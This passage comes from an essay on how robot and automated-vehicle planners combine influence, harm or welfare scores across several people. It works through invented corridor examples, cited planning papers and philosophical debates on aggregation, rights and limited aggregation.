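The "total influence" that a planner minimises can be calculated in several ways. If the planner adds the signed scores, the robot's swerve has a total influence of zero on Ana and Ben, because −0.50 and +0.50 cancel out. If it adds the absolute values instead, the total is 1.00.

Ignoring the signs would make the scores useless for choosing an action. The baseline action scores zero towards everybody, and a sum of absolute values can't be lower than zero, so the planner would take the baseline action whenever it was available. It would also penalize making room for people. Squaring the scores would have the same effect.

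Minimax loss is almost as strict. Even with the tie-break, an action can beat the baseline only if nobody loses and somebody gains. If every departure from the baseline would make someone in a crowd worse off, a planner using this rule follows the baseline, however much everyone else would gain from a different action. The signed sum allows the robot to impose a loss on one person to benefit another, which some moral views forbid.

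A designer can also report help and hindrance separately. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) uses one metric, Responsibility, for easing a conflict and another, Engagement, for worsening it. The paper notes that an agent can worsen a conflict without malice, since stepping out of one person's way may put it in the path of someone further off. In a single net score, these two effects could cancel out and both go unnoticed.

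The metrics from Probst and colleagues cover two agents at a time, so scoring a robot in a crowd requires combining results from many pairs. The metrics express each agent's contribution as a share of the conflict in that pair, so averaging over the pairs gives a trivial conflict the same weight as a near-collision. Suppose a robot resolves 10% of a conflict of size 10 with one person and 90% of a conflict of size 1 with another. Its average share is 50%, but it has resolved only 1.9 of the 11 units of conflict, or 17%.

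### A crash with a low total

In the scene with one vehicle behind a car and another crossing in front, George and colleagues call hard acceleration socially optimal. It scores −0.1 towards the vehicle behind. The paper misprints the score towards the crossing vehicle as an inequality that puts it both below zero and far above 0.1. The surrounding text describes the car as only lightly assertive, so the researchers presumably meant a small positive number. They compare acceleration with braking, whose scores have the opposite signs. The car affects the vehicle behind more strongly than the crossing one, so braking has the higher total.

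Both actions end in a collision, and the comparison leaves out gentle acceleration, which avoided one. So the example illustrates what it means for one action to have less influence than another, but it is not advice on driving.

In the experiment with eight agents, the researchers first rule out the actions that lead to a collision and then look for the lowest mean among the rest. If a collision were instead just another term in the sum, enough extra room for other people could outweigh it. The designer must also decide which collisions the filter covers. George and colleagues note that one agent's nudge can cause another agent to hit a third, and a filter that checked only the ego agent's collisions would let such an action through.

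### Learning to leave things for others

Researchers had tried out similar rules on robots that learn by trial and error before George and colleagues applied them to FeAR. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, started from the problem that a robot's instructions never mention everything it should leave intact. Their acting agent finishes its own task, after which other agents use the same space. In simplified form, it maximises:

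α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the reward others can expect afterwards

α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if α₁ is 0, it ignores itself. The agent doesn't have to know who will come after it, because it uses a range of things others might want, with a probability for each.

One example shows how the rule for combining other people's rewards changes what the acting agent does. Several agents want to play with a doll, and each loses a point for every step it takes. The acting agent plays with the doll and then has to leave it somewhere.

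| What the acting agent counts | Where it leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| The average reward of the others | Close to most of them |
| The worst case | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only, compared with the starting position | Where it was, because moving it would harm one agent |

A rule that maximizes the worst-case reward can express either fairness between people or caution about uncertain predictions. If the possible rewards belong to several people, the rule protects the person who would do worst. If they are several guesses about what one person wants, it protects that person against the worst guess.

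The coefficients matter as much as the formula. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit. The second agent, a gardener, has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the gardener a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it takes a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. The acting agent finds the fence worthwhile because it would count the third agent's walk through the garden as a loss of 200 points.

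Alamdari and colleagues also tested two agents active at the same time. Each had to make a box in a factory, and they had only one key to the factory. The table shows the rewards after training when the acting agent gave its own reward a weight of 1 and the second agent's reward different weights.

| Weight on the second agent | What the acting agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
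|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Goes first and returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the other a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the other's points a weight of just over 1/90 relative to its own. If it lets the other go first, it loses 8 points and the other avoids losing 8. The total is the same whoever waits, so a planner that maximised the unweighted sum would not prefer either order.

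In a version where the second agent started after the first had left, the total reward was highest when the first agent gave a middle weight to the effects on the second. At a high weight, the first agent carried extra materials to the factory, although the second could have fetched them with the same effort or less.

All of these tests took place in small grid worlds, with other agents that followed fixed policies. In the version that counts effects on others only once the agent has finished, an agent that expects to leave others worse off may do better by never finishing. The paper proves that this can't happen if the agent receives a negative reward at every step, future rewards count as much as present ones, and the agent can finish from any situation.

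### Comparing one person's loss with another's

To add up rewards or compare losses, a designer has to assume that different people's figures are on the same scale. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual interests into a joint decision, classify rules by how much comparison between people each rule requires. The economists Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers did much of this work.

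To use a sum, we have to be able to say that gaining an option matters as much to Ana as losing one matters to Ben, but we don't have to know which of them is better off to begin with. If we added ten options to Ben's count in every column of the corridor table, all four totals would rise by ten, so their order would stay the same. Minimax loss requires the same kind of comparison between changes, because we have to identify the larger of two losses.

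Scoring an action by the smallest number of options anyone has requires us to compare levels instead. We need to know that Ben with four options is worse off than Ana with twelve, but not by how much. For instance, replacing every count with its logarithm would not change which action scores highest.

Counting the people helped and hindered requires no comparison between people, since it depends only on whether each person gains or loses. But it ignores the size of the effect, so taking half of Ben's options counts the same as taking one of Ana's twenty. The count also has to include everyone the robot hinders, even those who can be identified only from the group scores of George and colleagues.

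A designer who doesn't trust any common scale for options can multiply the counts instead of adding them. The products are 800 for keeping going, 720 for swerving, 924 for slowing down and 840 for speeding up, so slowing down has the highest score. Counting each of Ana's options five times would multiply every product by five and leave the order unchanged. Multiplying still involves a value judgement, because it treats doubling one person's options as exactly making up for halving another's. It also can't rank the actions if each one leaves someone with no options, because every product is then zero.

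FeAR can make these comparisons look easier than they are, since all of its scores run from −1 to 1. Two people can both score +0.50 even if one has to pause for a moment and the other is pinned against a wall. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that rewards present the same difficulty, since different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They suggest that a designer could correct for this with the caring coefficients, but add that suitable values may be hard to find. In the garden example, the gardener loses 20 points because the researchers decided that trampled flowers are as bad as 20 extra steps.

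Some researchers have estimated such weights from recordings of people's behavior. Remy and colleagues object that the result is hard to interpret. A driver's goals may combine progress, safety, personal preferences and effort, so it isn't clear which of these a weight on that driver's welfare represents. Considerate drivers are also hard to distinguish from those who are just following a local custom.

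Leaving someone out of the calculation gives them a weight of zero. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), the planner adds a cost for making a human driver worse off than in an alternative situation, such as one without the automated car. The paper also tests a scene with a third agent, which reacts to the automated car but receives no courtesy from it. The paper warns that a very courteous car then has an incentive to bring about whatever suits the human driver best, which may not be practical on real roads. It suggests this behavior for settings where people have priority over all other autonomous agents. If the third agent were carrying a passenger, the automated car would ignore that passenger's interests.

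### Two rules called "Rawlsian"

George and colleagues describe minimising the largest FeAR score as Rawlsian, after the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. Alamdari and colleagues use the label for a different rule, which maximises the expected reward of whoever would end up worst off. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) uses it in the same way.

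Minimising the largest loss favours the person who would lose most, who may not be the person with the fewest options. In the corridor, speeding up removes eight of Ana's options and scores +0.40, so minimax loss ranks it below keeping going and slowing down. But Ana still has twelve options afterwards, more than Ben or Chi. Ben has the fewest options in all four cases, and speeding up gives him seven, so it is the best action for the worst-off person. A planner that minimised the largest loss would leave Ben with four, since the robot did not cause the limits imposed by the wall beside him.

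The rule based on levels is closer to what Rawls had in mind, but neither rule is very close. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society and people's prospects over a whole life, whereas the person with the least room to move for two seconds might be the richest and healthiest in the building. A designer who wants others to understand the planner would do better to describe the rule than to name it after Rawls.

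Both rules also ignore how many people are affected. If Ana's four colleagues were with her, the sum would change a great deal, but the largest loss and the smallest number of options would stay the same.

The prioritarian approach, described by Brandão and colleagues, gives priority to people who have little without depending only on the person who has least. It applies a function to each person's welfare and then adds up the results. The function flattens out, so a gain counts for less the better off someone already is. How quickly it flattens can decide the outcome. In the corridor, adding up the square roots of the option counts favours swerving, adding up their logarithms favours slowing down, and minimising the sum of their reciprocals, as in Heitzig and Potham's rule, favours speeding up. All three rules give priority to people with few options, so committing to that priority does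 not settle what the robot should do.

### Fair routes for a rescue drone

Brandão and colleagues translated several principles of fairness into instructions for planning a robot's whole route instead of a single move. They used census data to simulate a drone searching for victims in Oxford after a disaster. The drone starts from a base in the city centre, where many students live.

| Principle | Instruction to the planner |
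|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Find people from each group in proportion to their share of the population |
| Rawlsian | Raise the number of visits to the least-visited area, or the share of people found from the least-represented group, as far as possible |
| Sufficientarian | Guarantee each area or group a minimum |
| Prioritarian | Give extra attention less value the more of it an area or group already receives |
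| Affirmative action | Aim for proportions that someone has chosen in advance |

If the drone thoroughly searched the area around its base, more than half of the people it found would be aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city's population. This bias arises because the drone prioritizes crowded areas close to its base, not because anyone told it to favor young people. It could be serious in a disaster, since older people may be less able to survive without help.

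The researchers then looked for routes with the best combinations of fairness and number of people found. On these routes, 17% to 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. One route was fairer than the thorough search of the centre and also found slightly more people. After that, each gain in fairness meant finding fewer people, because older residents live further from the centre and further apart. None of the routes achieved exact parity.

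In one case, aiming for strict equality made things worse for everyone. When the planner aimed for equal numbers of men and women, it found fewer of each than when it aimed for the proportions in the population. A similar rule in the corridor would rank an action that left Ana, Ben and Chi with two options each above one that left them with twelve, seven and ten.

A route that the planner had optimised for fairness across ethnic groups was still biased by age and gender. Brandão and colleagues also mention research showing that pedestrian detectors miss children considerably more often than adults. Any aggregation rule will leave out a child whom the robot doesn't detect, because that child has no score.

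The researchers suggest showing the people responsible for the drone which trade-offs are possible and letting them choose, instead of choosing one formula. The same approach can narrow down the options in the corridor. Slowing down is at least as good as keeping going for all three people and better for two of them, so a designer can discard keeping going without comparing one person with another. Switching from any of the three remaining actions to another would leave somebody with fewer options, so choosing among them requires a value judgement. A robot has no time to consult anyone in the corridor, but the building's managers and the people who work there could discuss such cases before it arrives.

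### Adding up a whole journey

Route planners usually give each step a penalty and find the route with the lowest total. Many fairness rules don't fit this method, because whether a step improves the balance depends on whom the robot has already met. Brandão and colleagues tried giving each patch of the map its own unfairness score and adding up the scores along a drone's route. The drone found about as many people as before, but the route was twice as unfair by the original measure. This shortcut favours areas that each resemble the city as a whole, although a fair route could also combine a young neighbourhood with an old one.

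Minimax loss has the same problem if a planner applies it one moment at a time. Suppose a robot in a hallway must get in the way of either Dan or Eve at three different moments, and each time it would restrict Dan by 0.3 or Eve by 0.4. The robot restricts Dan every time because his loss is smaller, so he loses 0.9 in total and Eve loses nothing. If it had restricted Eve once, Dan would have lost 0.6 and Eve 0.4, reducing the largest total loss from 0.9 to 0.6. The robot would need to recognise Dan and keep track of his earlier losses to find this solution.

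## How a combined score can violate individual rights

A planner that minimizes the sum of signed scores can choose to take away every safe move a person has. That loss scores +1, the highest score FeAR allows. If the same action gives 101 other people 1% more options each, their scores add up to −1.01. The total is then −0.01, which is lower than the baseline action's score of zero, so the planner chooses this action over the baseline.

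The calculation works for any loss L to one person and any gain g to each of N others. The gains outweigh the loss when:

N × g > L, or N > L / g

In the invented corridor example, Ben's loss from swerving is 0.50. If everyone else gained one option for every twenty they had, a gain of 0.05 each, eleven people would be enough to outweigh his loss. Fewer people are needed when the gains are larger. Someone whose options double scores −1, so two such people outweigh a third who loses all their options.

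Ruling out collisions beforehand blocks only the most extreme cases. A person whose options fall from twenty to one can still avoid a collision by taking the remaining option. That loss scores 0.95, so a gain of 1% for each of 96 other people outweighs it.

A designer could instead measure harm and give death a very large figure, for example by counting a death as a million and a short delay as one. A single robot in a corridor never delays a million people, so it would never accept a death to avoid delays. But a manufacturer that sets the top speed for a whole fleet may save a few seconds for several million people with one decision. A larger figure for death raises the number of delays needed to outweigh it, but enough delays will outweigh any finite figure.

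### Why some philosophers refuse to add people up

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of going to the dentist, which is unpleasant but prevents worse pain. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, allows the same trade between different people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that this applies one person's way of choosing to a whole society, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Unlike the dentist's patient, who benefits from their own pain, Ben gets nothing from the room that the robot's swerve gives Ana.

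Rawls also held that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is, as *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* (2020) notes. A society consists of separate people, so a principle that suits a single life may not suit a society.

The objection does not apply when the person who bears the loss also gets the gain. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but whose driver, Bob, would need ten to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have, though he may argue that there was a better option.

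Robert Nozick drew a stronger conclusion from the separateness of persons in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, limits on how we may treat a person no matter how much others would gain. In a passage that *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes, he argues that using one person for another's benefit does not sufficiently respect that they are separate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he concluded that only a minimal state is legitimate. A designer can use side constraints without accepting that view of politics.

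Nozick's constraints protect people's capacity to make plans for their lives and act on them (Essential Scholars, 2022). A robot that makes someone wait two seconds hardly affects that capacity, but one that crushes their leg may impair it. If every lost option counted as a violation of rights, a robot could barely enter an occupied corridor. A workable constraint therefore has to prohibit specific kinds of treatment, such as injuring or trapping someone.

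Respecting rights is also different from minimising the number of violations. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* discusses a sheriff who could stop others from killing several innocent people by killing one innocent person. If rights were a goal, such as minimising innocent deaths, the sheriff should kill the one. Nozick holds that the sheriff must not kill and has no competing duty to stop others from killing.

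Critics think Nozick's conclusion is too strong. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may be a good reason to limit what we take from one person for the sake of others, but it doesn't follow that we may never take anything.

### Comparing people one at a time

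Even if nobody is using anyone, we can ask whether the number of people on each side should matter. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin, giving each person a 50% chance of surviving. He would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

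His reason is that none of the five would lose more than David would. When five people die, no one suffers a loss five times as large, just as no one has a migraine when many people have minor headaches. On this view, the −1.01 in the opening example does not represent a benefit that anybody receives, because none of the 101 people gains more than 0.01.

Taurek accepts that numbers can matter when people share a resource. A Coast Guard captain with one ship may have a duty to rescue the many people at the north end of an island before the few in the south. If people with a claim on the ship didn't know where they would be, they could all have agreed to this policy in advance, because it gives each of them the best chance of rescue. But people who live permanently in the south would have no reason to agree.

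Robots in a public building are often a shared resource too. Someone who walks by the wall one day and in the middle of the corridor the next could accept a rule that favours the majority, but a wheelchair user who must always take the narrow side would, like the southern islanders, lose almost every time.

In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each objection has to rest on what the principle would mean for an individual. In his example, an accident at a television station has left Jones trapped and suffering painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, so the station must interrupt the match.

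Van Gils (2019) discusses two difficulties for this approach. The "number problem" is that comparing equal complaints one by one seems to give no reason to save five people instead of one. The "aggregation problem" is that a great many serious harms may never outweigh one that is slightly worse.

Scanlon and the philosopher Frances Kamm tried to justify saving the larger number of people without adding up their claims. Doggett's *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* gives an example in which Alan needs a whole supply of medicine to survive, while Bob and Christine need half each. On Kamm and Scanlon's view, Alan's and Bob's claims balance, so Christine's claim should break the tie. Otherwise we would decide as if she weren't there. Doggett rejects their arguments. A defender of Taurek can reply that tossing a coin takes account of Christine, because it gives her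 the same chance as the others.

### The case for adding people up

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies to Taurek that we already understand what it means to add up suffering. A person might reasonably think that fifty minor headaches would be worse for them than one migraine, because they would suffer more in total. Fifty people with one such headache each suffer about as much in total, even though nobody feels all of it. Parfit also denies that saving five people instead of David shows less concern for David. He argues that more people count for more because we give equal weight to saving each person.

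Taurek argued that David could keep the drug for himself if it were his, so a stranger could also give it to him. Parfit disagrees because he thinks David's permission is to favour his *own* life, and it does not extend to someone who would lose nothing either way. A robot choosing between strangers is in that person's position, so David's permission does not apply to it. The owner of an automated car might instead claim a permission to favour the people inside it, but the car would then not be treating everyone on the road impartially.

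The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare made a related reply to the charge that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* quotes him as saying that concern for people means seeking their good, so equal concern means giving equal weight to their interests. On this view, adding up everyone's interests respects each of them. His reply does not answer Ben's complaint that he bears a burden for benefits that go entirely to others.

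Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that anyone who ranks outcomes from better to worse will find it hard to avoid adding up even tiny harms. His argument proceeds in small steps:

1. One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations.
2. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries.
3. By repeating this step, we eventually reach a vast number of mild headaches.
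4. If each outcome is better than the next, one death is better than that number of headaches.

Someone who rejects the conclusion can say that one step fails because no number of the lesser harms can outweigh the greater one. *Headaches, Lives and Value* (Dorsey, 2009) defends this view, arguing that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. Norcross finds such a failure implausible. If the first step failed, one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

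The other way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Norcross illustrates the problem with a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, the driver has no best option. A robot's planner with such a ranking would also have no best option.

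Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to introduce one. He considers several ways this might differ from killing someone to relieve headaches. Drivers may have voted for the government that sets the limits, benefited from them, or freely accepted the risk. But some victims are children, and others die from air pollution without going near a car. Many adults, too, can reach shops or doctors only by road.

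We also don't know who will die because of a speed limit, but Norcross denies that this matters. He imagines one law that orders the execution of two people already picked at random, and another that orders the same for two people to be picked tomorrow. The second law is no better. This is a strong reply to the view that a harmful policy is acceptable because its victims are unknown. However, both laws kill people deliberately, whereas road deaths are a side effect of faster travel. Someone who objects to *using* people could therefore reject both laws and still accept some speed limits. The same person could accept a small risk from a delivery fleet but reject a planner that traps Ben to make room for Ana.

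### Adding only the claims that are strong enough

Parfit suggests that the urgency of a person's claim need not match the badness of the outcome. Many small harms could add up to a worse outcome than one great harm, even though the person facing the great harm has the more urgent claim to help.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, looks for a rule that fits two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from becoming permanently bedridden instead of saving one person from death. But they would save one person from death before sparing any number a very minor harm. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out his rule, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

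1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, taking their strength into account.

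Mann (2026) defends this kind of theory, calling it "the Relevance View". It implies that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart says that an ideal theory of this kind would save the people facing paraplegia in his example instead of the one facing death, but would still save Jones from his shocks despite all the football viewers.

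Suppose a planner ignored any gain smaller than a tenth of the largest loss anyone else would suffer. It would then ignore the gains of the 101 people who get 1% each when someone else loses everything. But it would still count the gains of eleven people who get 10% each, and their total of 110% would outweigh that person's 100% loss. The threshold protects people from severe losses for the sake of trivial benefits to others, but moderate benefits can still add up to outweigh such losses.

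Thresholds can also produce strange reversals, as the philosopher Joe Horton has argued. In the table's invented example, the numbers are the strengths of people's claims, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side.

| Who is present | Claims on side A | Claims on side B | Which side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original group | 10 claims of 50 = 500 | 100 claims of 6 = 600 | B |
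| The newcomers alone | 1 claim of 100 = 100 | 2 claims of 101 = 202 | B |
| Everyone together | 500 + 100 = 600 | 202, because the claims of 6 no longer count | A |

Side B wins when the planner considers either group alone but loses when it considers everyone together, even though side B's newcomers are more numerous and have stronger claims than side A's. The newcomer with a claim of 100 makes all the claims of 6 too weak to count. A robot with this rule could therefore decide differently depending on whether its planner treated two groups of pedestrians as one scene or two. Hart argues that such results are not reason enough to reject limited aggregation, but a designer would still have to decide where each scene begins and ends.

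### Keeping one's own influence low

A planner that minimises its agent's own influence partly resembles Nozick's sheriff, because it gives the agent a special concern with its own actions rather than responsibility for everything that happens. For example, if two other robots trap someone while the ego agent takes its baseline action, the ego agent's individual score is zero.

But the planner still treats this concern as a goal, so it can harm one person to reduce harm to others. Suppose another robot is about to leave five people with three options each instead of four. The ego agent can stop it, but only by taking a position that cuts a sixth person's options from ten to one. The five people each score (3 − 4) / 3 = −0.33, and the sixth scores +0.90. The sum is about −0.77, so the planner traps the sixth person. A side constraint against trapping people would forbid this.

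A planner that counted only losses would keep its baseline action here, as the side constraint requires. It could violate the constraint, though, if an obstacle made the baseline action impossible. Suppose the robot then had to either trap one person, for a score of 0.90, or slightly hinder three people, for 0.40 each. The planner would trap the one person, because 0.90 is less than the combined 1.20. For Nozick, the lower total would not justify trapping someone.

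### The transplant case

Beckers and colleagues use a well-known example to show that adding up harm can give a different result from adding up utility. A surgeon could save five dying patients, who each need a different organ, by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, and transplanting his organs. Maximising the number of survivors means killing him. But Beckers and colleagues argue that if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. Minimising the total harm therefore forbids the operation.

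This answer depends heavily on what the default means. The patients will die without new organs. If their default is to decline and die, they lose nothing when the hospital leaves Billy alone. If their default is staying alive and as ill as they are today, they fall below it when they die. The table applies the researchers' formula for harm to both defaults and to a third, in which the patients are cured. It uses a utility of 1 for good health, 0 for death and an invented value of 0.4 for the patients' present illness.

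| Default for each patient | Harm if the hospital kills Billy | Harm if it leaves Billy alone | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying of the illness (0) | 1 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Being as ill as today (0.4) | 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 | Kill him |
| Being cured (1) | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Kill him |

The operation causes less harm than not operating whenever the patients' default is above 0.2. Counting only harm that the hospital causes does not protect Billy either, because Beckers and colleagues' definition lets a failure to act count as a cause, and the patients would have lived if the hospital had operated.

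Beckers and colleagues themselves choose "cured" as the default when they compare the two treatments for a deadly disease. They could reply that the transplant case is different because the patients have no right to Billy's organs. This is a good reason to choose a lower default, but it does not come from the formula. The calculation can protect Billy's right only if the designer recognises that right when setting the default.

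Beckers and colleagues also suggest treating Billy as a group of one, so that their penalty for disproportionate harm to a group protects him. But five patients are a small group too. If the calculation covers the whole town, the average harm is close to zero whichever choice the hospital makes. If the patients' default is being cured, both choices then incur the penalty, so the comparison again depends on the sum of harms, which counts against Billy.

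A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog defends one version of the operation, in which one person is killed to save five in an epidemic, because people who didn't know which of the six they would be could agree to it. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a 5/6 chance of dying without the policy and a 1/6 chance with it. One reply, suggested by Taurek's islanders, is that people who already know they are healthy have much less reason to agree.

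### Headaches, deaths and small risks

Beckers and colleagues' approach to harm also has to deal with a puzzle about risk. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, sets out three judgements that many people find plausible:

- One premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches lasting a day.
- Five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse than one death.
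- Five million people each having such a headache is worse than each of them running that risk.

These judgements form a cycle. One death is worse than five million headaches, which are worse than five million small risks, which are worse than one death. Norcross concludes that we should give up the first judgement. The judgement that the risks are worse than one death is easy to defend, since they amount to five expected deaths. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%.

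Beckers and colleagues reply that people are imagining different risks in the two comparisons. When people compare the risks with headaches, Norcross has them think of driving to buy headache medicine, a familiar risk that they treat as zero. When they compare the risks with one certain death, they think of a poisonous gas in a city, an unfamiliar risk that they exaggerate. Once Beckers and colleagues adjust the probabilities to match these perceptions, the drive counts as causing almost no harm and the gas as causing a great deal, so there is no circle.

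This may explain why people make all three judgements, but it is less convincing as advice. The expected number of deaths is five in both situations. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may have a good reason to accept the familiar risk, since they value being free to drive to a pharmacy and don't value living near a source of poisonous gas. A designer could count that freedom directly as a benefit instead of understating the risk. If a planner used adjusted probabilities, a delivery robot's risk might count heavily when the robot was new and hardly at all once people were used to it, even if it injured just as many people.

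Adjusting probabilities doesn't protect a single victim either. Suppose one policy is certain to injure one person, and another gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same injury. Both lead to one expected injury, but Beckers and colleagues note that people find it especially troubling to single out one victim. If the planner exaggerates small risks and treats each chance as one in five hundred, it counts the shared risk as two injuries and so prefers to injure the one person for certain.

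The adjustment also does not support Norcross's first judgement. However small the harm of a headache, enough headaches will add up to more harm than one death. Beckers and colleagues therefore need their separate penalty for concentrating harm on one person.

### Restrictions that wrong someone and restrictions that don't

Influence scores leave out much of what makes a restriction right or wrong. In each row of this invented table, both actions remove the same number of options from the same person.

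| What differs | A restriction that seems permissible | A restriction that seems wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A therapy robot holds a patient's arm still, as they agreed | It goes on holding the arm after the patient asks it to stop |
| Right of way | A delivery robot crosses in front of a cyclist on a green light | It crosses on a red light |
| Promises | A robot parks in a free bay | It parks in a bay that the building promised to a wheelchair user |
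| Justification | A robot closes a fire door to keep smoke out of a ward | It closes the door to stop a patient from complaining |

Consent is difficult to establish in shared spaces. Entering a building where robots operate does not necessarily mean accepting the risk, because a person may have no alternative, as Norcross points out about people who use the roads. For example, someone who needs the only step-free entrance has hardly agreed to let robots block it.

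A promise can give someone a claim that benefiting more people does not override. Taurek points out that if the five had a contract for his drug, his preference for David would not release him from it. In a smaller example from Beckers and colleagues, someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't can count as causing harm, even though this is only an omission. A designer could build promises and requests to stop into the FeAR baseline, as with the right of way. But breaking a promise would then only add to the robot's score, and enough small gains to other people could still cancel out that addition.

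An action with no measured influence can also be wrong. Suppose, in another version of the corridor example, that Chi collapses in cardiac arrest. A robot carrying a defibrillator can continue on its normal route and ignore Chi. This is its baseline action, so its influence score is zero for everyone. Yet Chi needs help that the robot could easily bring, and helping would only make the others wait briefly.

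To reach Chi in time, the robot has to speed through the corridor while Ana and Ben keep out of its way. For a few seconds, Ben can only stand still, so his options fall from four to one, and Ana's fall from twenty to five. Each loss scores +0.75. A planner that counted only these losses would get a total of +1.50 and ignore Chi. But Chi could die, while Ana and Ben would lose only a few seconds, so rescuing Chi seems clearly permissible. On Voorhoeve's view, the rescue would still be right if a thousand people had to wait, because their claims would be too weak to count against Chi's.

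The rescue would be harder to justify if the robot could reach Chi only by running into Ben and breaking his leg. A planner that added up utilities would probably still rescue Chi, since a death is worse than a broken leg. Nozick's side constraints would forbid it, because Chi's need for help does not give the robot a right to injure Ben.

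## Protecting individuals with limits and priorities

An agent that adds up an action's effects on everyone may choose an action that harms one person badly. To guard against this, a designer can keep the sum but add a rule that caps what anyone can lose, ranks some people or interests ahead of others, or penalises actions that concentrate harm on a few people.

### A cap on each person's loss

Suppose the robot in the invented corridor example may not remove more than 25% of anyone's baseline options. Swerving would remove 50% of Ben's and speeding up would remove 40% of Ana's, so the cap rules out both. Neither keeping going nor slowing down reduces anyone's options. Slowing down has the lower sum (−0.15, compared with 0 for keeping going), so the robot slows down, whereas without the cap it would have sped up.

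Like minimax loss, the cap protects Ana, who has the most options, at the expense of Ben, who has the fewest. A designer who finds that perverse could instead set a floor, such as requiring the robot to leave everyone at least three options. This floor rules out only swerving, and the robot then speeds up.

Both limits have gaps. If the planner resets the cap in every time window, the robot can repeatedly take 20% of the same person's options. A cap on individual scores would also fail to restrict robots that block the same moves, so the designer would have to cap the group's score as well.

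### When every action breaks the limit

A cap can also be impossible to meet. The robot whose path is obstructed must either trap one person, for a loss of 0.90, or hinder three people, for a loss of 0.40 each. Both actions exceed a cap of 0.25, so the robot needs a fallback rule. The table compares four such rules.

| Fallback rule | Trap one person | Hinder three people | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
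| Drop the cap and add up the losses | 0.90 | 1.20 | Trap one |
| Count the people above the cap | 1 | 3 | Trap one |
| Add up the amounts above the cap | 0.65 | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 | Hinder three |
| Make the largest loss as small as possible | 0.90 | 0.40 | Hinder three |

Dropping the cap is the easiest rule to program, but it removes the protection just when somebody needs it. A designer who added the cap to prevent severe losses has reason to prefer one of the last two rules.

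### Ranking people or interests

A strict priority ordering puts one consideration first and uses the next only to break ties. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risk in that order. One argument for ranking pedestrians and cyclists first is that they suffer a disproportionate share of deaths and severe injuries in collisions.

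In the corridor, putting Ben first makes the robot speed up, and putting Ana or Chi first makes it swerve. Nobody else's options affect the choice, because there is no tie to break. Ties are even rarer when the planner works with exact probabilities. A difference of one in a billion in a pedestrian's risk would then determine the action, even if the other action spared a motorcyclist a risk of one in a hundred. The designer can set the planner to ignore small differences, but must then decide what counts as small.

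Ranking interests is easier to defend than ranking people. A planner could put life first, then freedom from injury, and then freedom of movement, whoever is affected. Under this ordering, the robot with the defibrillator would go to Chi. But applied strictly, it would also require every vehicle to move very slowly, because any reduction in the risk of death, however tiny, would justify any delay.

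### A penalty for concentrated harm

The penalty for disproportionate harm that Beckers and colleagues propose has two parameters, α and β. The designer lists the groups to protect, and the score of a policy is then:

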